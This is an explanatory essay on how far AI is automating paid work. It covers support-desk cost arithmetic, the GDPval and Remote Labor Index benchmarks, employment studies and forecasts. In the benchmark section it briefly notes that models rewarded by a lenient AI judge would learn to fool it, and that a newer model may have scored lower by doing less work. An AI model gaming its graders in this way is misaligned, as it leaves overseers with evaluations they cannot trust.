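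Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer support jobs because of a voice bot, but later reversed course completely. Staff and their union had noticed that customer contacts were rising, not falling, and in August the bank admitted that its assessment had been wrong, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

By 2023, a chatbot at Ikea's largest franchisee was handling about 47% of enquiries, and many of the other callers wanted help designing a room. The company kept about 8,500 call-centre workers and retrained them as remote design advisers, according to PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* (2026). This fits Agrawal and colleagues' account that cheap prediction makes the remaining judgement more valuable, though the retraining depended on the company finding customers who would pay for design advice.

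Part of the reason companies rehire may be that their records were incomplete. In a survey of 2,000 US hiring managers by the recruitment firm Robert Half, 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire Staff Quickly* (2026) reports that 40% of these managers cited knowledge or context that the AI couldn't replace. The survey covers all kinds of jobs, not just customer support, and Robert Half benefits when companies rehire.

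### When the remaining cases decide the cost

Suppose a company gets 1,000 support cases. People can handle 700 routine ones for $6 each and 300 harder ones for $20 each, for a total of $10,200. The company installs an AI system that costs $1 per case, closes the 700 routine cases and hands the rest over to people. Those 300 cases now cost $22 each for people to handle, because the customers have to explain their problems again. The new total is $7,600. The system closed 70% of the cases but saved only about 25% of the cost, since the cases it left were the expensive ones.

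This ignores wrong answers. Suppose the system gets 35 of the 700 routine cases wrong and people would have got 14 wrong. If each wrong answer costs w dollars, the company saves

2,600 − 21w

which is zero when w is about $124.

The company could also let the system answer 100 of the harder cases. That would avoid 100 handovers and save another $2,200. But if the system gets 30 of these cases wrong where people would have got 5 wrong, the total saving becomes 4,800 − 46w.

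| Cost of a wrong answer | Saving if the system closes 70% | Saving if it closes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,180 | $3,880 |
| $100 | $500 | $200 |
| $300 | −$3,700 | −$9,000 |

A company should let the system answer as much as it can if a wrong answer only leads to a second chat. But the same system loses money if its errors lose customers or lead to mistakes on tax forms, and a higher resolution rate then increases the loss. A resolution rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a company can do without its support staff unless the company also knows what the errors cost.

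The loss would mostly disappear if the system could identify which of its answers were wrong. Handing over all 35 mistaken routine cases would cost $770, or $22 each, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs much more than that. Good calibration can therefore be worth more than a few points of extra accuracy.

The cases that people handle also supply the record of new problems. When the company launches a product, its old chats contain no fixes for it, so someone has to work out the first good answers, unless the system can do so and check the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if the best agents rely on suggestions and contribute fewer answers of their own, later versions of the model will be worse at new problems. A company that keeps only enough staff for today's difficult cases may save money for a while but then have little to train the next model on.

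## Paid work across occupations

Customer support is repetitive, well recorded and partly checkable, so it can't show which of these properties makes a job easy to automate. Other occupations have only one of them.

Economists used to predict which tasks computers would take over by whether the tasks were routine. This worked well at first. A 2003 model by David Autor and colleagues, in which computers replace routine tasks, fitted the data on demand for labour. According to a review by Epoch AI, AI then began to do work that this scheme had rated as safe, and newer attempts to say which jobs are exposed agree very little. A 2013 study put about half of US employment at high risk of automation, while a 2016 study that rated tasks instead of whole occupations put 9% of jobs across the OECD countries at high risk. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers thought machines would be able to do everything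 that truck drivers and shop assistants do in about ten years. Their suggestions for the last occupation to be automated included philosopher and AI researcher.

### Two tests made from paid work

A more direct method is to give models the kind of work that people pay for. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client from a price list. The average task takes a professional seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. (The disguise was imperfect, since xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned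 its own name.)

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026, according to Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026).

That increase could save a lot of working time. Suppose a professional spends an hour checking the model's result on a seven-hour task, and does the whole task themselves if the result isn't good enough. The average time per task is then 4.7 hours at a score of 47.6% and 2.2 hours at 83%. This estimate is too pessimistic in treating every result that lost the comparison as useless, and too optimistic in assuming that the check catches every failure.

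*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole projects instead. It contains 240 finished jobs, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, each with the brief, the input files and the freelancer's work. Many involve 3D models, architecture, animation or music. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides.

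Manus, the best agent in the first tests, passed 2.5% of the projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Nearly half of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality and over a third were incomplete. One agent delivered an 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a pass rate of 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Anthropic's Fable 5, and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists this as the highest score. Part of the rise came from letting Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $30 in the first tests, and from having a second agent criticise its drafts.

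| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | A reasonable client would accept it as equal or better |
| Best score, first tests (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
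| Later in 2026 | 83% (March) | 15.8% (July) |

### Why the scores are so far apart

Models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer, so the results don't fit the explanation that a 29-hour project is harder than a 7-hour task. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

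The type of output matters more. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GDPval tasks mostly require text and office files, while the Remote Labor Index favours work that people look at or listen to. AI models have been trained on an enormous amount of finished text. A finished 3D model of a ring is a poorer record of how to make one, because it doesn't show the many steps its designer took in the software. The agents also worked on Linux computers, which can't run some standard programs such as Photoshop.

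Visual work is also harder to check automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models it was far too generous, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human reviewers passed 6.3%. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom from an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that didn't match it. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around. If developers used such a judge to reward models in training, the models would learn to fool it.

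The most recent GDPval figures have the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, but the next two models are within 10 points and the margin of error is about 26. Brand and Burnham explain that this version of the test used an AI judge and compared models only with each other, so it can't show how they compare with professionals. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that GPT-6 Astra, which had just mastered the ARC games and the hardest FrontierMath problems, scored about 45 points below its predecessor. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means losing about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task and its predecessor took 45, so Astra may have done less work rather than been less able.

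Both tests give the model complete instructions and a single attempt, with no client to question. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt left out some of the context. Another test, APEX-Agents, hides the relevant files for law, banking and consulting tasks among unrelated ones. In February 2026, the best score was 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. Brand and Burnham therefore think that even models with top marks on these tests would change jobs rather than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

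### Software, the least repetitive work

Work doesn't have to be repetitive to be easy to automate. Programmers rarely write the same program twice, because they can copy the first one, yet programming has been one of the first jobs to be automated. Public archives hold vast amounts of code for models to learn from, often with a history of every change and a discussion of the reasons. A computer can also run a program's tests in seconds, which gives reinforcement learning a clear reward.

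AI researchers who expected their own occupation to be automated last were the first to automate a large part of it. Tawil reports that top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic have almost entirely automated their own coding. Models have improved since then. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% on a set of database migrations that OpenAI uses internally, up from 42.7% for the previous model.

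In his lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that engineers still have to decide what to build, which requires understanding customers and planning. They also have to test the software, fit it into customers' systems and understand it well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work before AI. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer would produce only 1.5 times as much.

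The estimate is rough, and models may eventually be able to do the other two thirds as well. Companies also keep records of plans, customer requests and failed releases, and a model could learn from these. But judging whether a plan was good is harder than checking whether a program passes its tests, so progress there will probably be slower.

### Physical work

Much physical work is very repetitive, and machines have long done it in factories, where every part arrives in the same position. But according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, robots still struggle in unstructured environments. As with office cleaning, there are few records to learn from. Practice is also slow, and mistakes can break things.

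Stanford HAI names self-driving vehicles as a notable exception, but they fit the same explanation. A car's cameras record nearly everything the driver sees, the driver has only a few controls, and a company can count collisions. So automation has tracked how well work is recorded and how easily results can be checked much more closely than how repetitive the work is.

### Employment so far

The best-known evidence of job losses is a 2025 study of US payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. It found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Older workers showed no such decline. A relative decline of 16% could mean, for example, that employment fell by 6% in exposed jobs and rose by 12% in other jobs.

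The decline in the payroll study is compatible with the study of support agents, in which beginners gained most from AI. A tool that gives beginners the knowledge of experienced colleagues makes them more productive, but it also gives the employer a reason to hire fewer of them. The payroll study can't show whether AI caused the decline, because technology companies, which employ many of the exposed workers, had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back at about the same time.

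Other studies find little or no harm. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* cites research in which industries with high exposure to AI added jobs about one percentage point faster than others, across all ages. Both results can be true if companies hire experienced people instead of beginners. Tawil mentions Yale's Budget Lab among those who dispute that AI has affected the labour market. Narayanan and his colleagues found that every company they looked at that had blamed AI for layoffs was under financial pressure. Upwork (2026) quotes the economist Nick Bloom on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, most of whom said AI had made little measurable difference to their firms so far. All of these studies came out before the strongest models of autumn 2026.

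Freelance markets react faster, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the job. According to an analysis of over 2.2 million Upwork projects reported by the Chinese business site Huxiu, postings in 2025 fell by 32% for writing and 20% for translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3% and all postings by 19.1%. Upwork's managers say that AI is reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. Since postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, some of the decline probably has causes other than AI.

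Small contracts are shrinking even though the best agent can finish only about one in six projects in the Remote Labor Index, at least half of which cost $200 or less. Writing and translation, which AI does well, are a small part of that index. Clients may also accept work below a professional's standard if they can make it themselves in ten minutes. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks concerned a task from an occupation other than the user's.

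Upwork says that the number of more complex freelance contracts, in which experts use AI within an established field, rose 72% in a year, and earnings from them rose 22%. The number of contracts for simpler AI production, such as generating images, rose 90%, but pay per contract fell 13%.

### Productivity and the labour share

National statistics are less informative because output per hour and the labour share, which is the part of national income paid to workers, both depend on many things besides AI.

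If AI saved 10% of the time in jobs that account for a tenth of all working hours, national productivity would rise by about 1%. That gain would be spread over the years it took companies to adopt AI, and ordinary changes in the economy can easily hide an effect of that size. Tawil notes that some economists, including Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman, already see AI's effect in the productivity figures.

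The labour share had been falling for decades before language models existed, and it falls whenever profits grow faster than wages. For example, a chip maker's record profits from data centre construction lower the national labour share even if AI has replaced no one.

### Why automating tasks need not remove jobs

When a service gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it. The elasticity of demand measures how much more. If it is 1, a small cut in price raises the quantity sold by the same percentage, so total spending stays the same.

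Suppose AI takes over 80% of the labour in a service at no cost, and the price falls in step, to a fifth of what it was. With an elasticity of e, customers buy 5^e times as much, and each unit needs a fifth of the labour. Employment compared with before is therefore

5^e / 5 = 5^(e − 1)

With an elasticity of 1.5 (the middle column of the table), customers buy about 11.2 times as much and employment rises to 224% of its old level. In the last column, labour was only half of the cost, so the price falls to 60%.

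| Elasticity of demand | Employment if labour was the whole cost | Employment if labour was half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 26% |
| 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 224% | 43% |

The optimistic results in the middle column depend on the strong assumptions that labour is the only cost, competition forces companies to pass on all the savings, wages stay the same, and demand responds as strongly to the last price cut as to the first. If rent, materials or profits make up half the price, employment falls by more than half even with an elasticity of 1.5.

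Automating part of an occupation's work has sometimes increased employment in it and sometimes reduced it. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and for a time employed more tellers, who spent less time counting money and more time selling services. Narayanan says that the number of radiologists has grown although AI can read scans, and that employment of translators has remained roughly stable. But mechanical looms sharply reduced hand-weavers' wages and employment in the early 19th century. Tawil illustrates fixed demand with a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. Automatic checkout doesn't lead customers to buy four times as many groceries.

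The example also assumes that people keep the remaining 20% of the work. If AI took over 99% and demand still had an elasticity of 1.5, employment would, by the same reasoning, be ten times its original level, but if AI took over 100%, there would be no jobs. Growth in partly automated occupations is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to employment if a machine could do the rest of the work as well.

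The Argument describes the rest as pursuing goals rather than completing tasks. Anthropic once let Claude run an office vending machine as a small business. Claude set prices, ordered stock and answered customers, but it gave refunds too freely and believed anyone who claimed to have a discount code. The business lost money for months, until Anthropic added a second AI to act as chief executive and track profit.

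### Forecasts

Tawil calls those who expect rapid automation of white-collar work "the alarmed". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and doubts that new jobs will make up for the losses. The economist Anton Korinek has written that labour might become "optional for the economy" if efforts to build artificial general intelligence succeed.

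These forecasts depend on AI becoming general. Mazeika and colleagues explain that when electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, those people could learn other work that the calculators couldn't do. An AI with general cognitive skills could learn the new work too. On this view, training has given today's models an ability to learn, and AI will eventually do the remaining 20% of a job.

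Narayanan expects AI to change work as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity could go wherever it was needed, and to reorganise factories around that. He also argues that AI is still unreliable. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks is useful if it always succeeds on the same 70%, but much less useful if it can fail on any task. In his team's tests of models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose only five or ten percentage points.

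He also doubts that prediction and reward yield general ability. He says that training works best where a computer can check the result, and that creativity is the hardest thing to check. In July 2026 he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great discoveries that connect unrelated fields. That claim has held up poorly, because an OpenAI model had already disproved the unit distance conjecture with an idea from another area of mathematics, and the autumn proofs followed. His point about checking has held up better, since all of these results were in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof.

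Slow adoption doesn't depend on this dispute, because even a very capable system would have to wait for clinical trials, new laws and companies willing to reorganise. But a general AI might help to redesign companies, which electricity couldn't do for factories. Tawil also mentions that new companies built around AI from the start could put pressure on slower rivals. If AI becomes general, the 40 years that factories needed may be a poor guide to how long adoption will take.

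Tawil's third group, "the excited", includes the investor Marc Andreessen and expects AI to create more work than it removes. For that to happen, either AI must remain unable to do some valuable tasks or customers must prefer a person to do them, as they might with therapists and judges.

A system that could only copy recorded skills would still automate a lot of work, since many existing jobs leave good records. Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940, and a new profession has no records to copy. People would do the new work first, and machines would then be trained on records of it. How long each new job lasted would depend on how many examples a model needed to learn it, and needing few examples is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.
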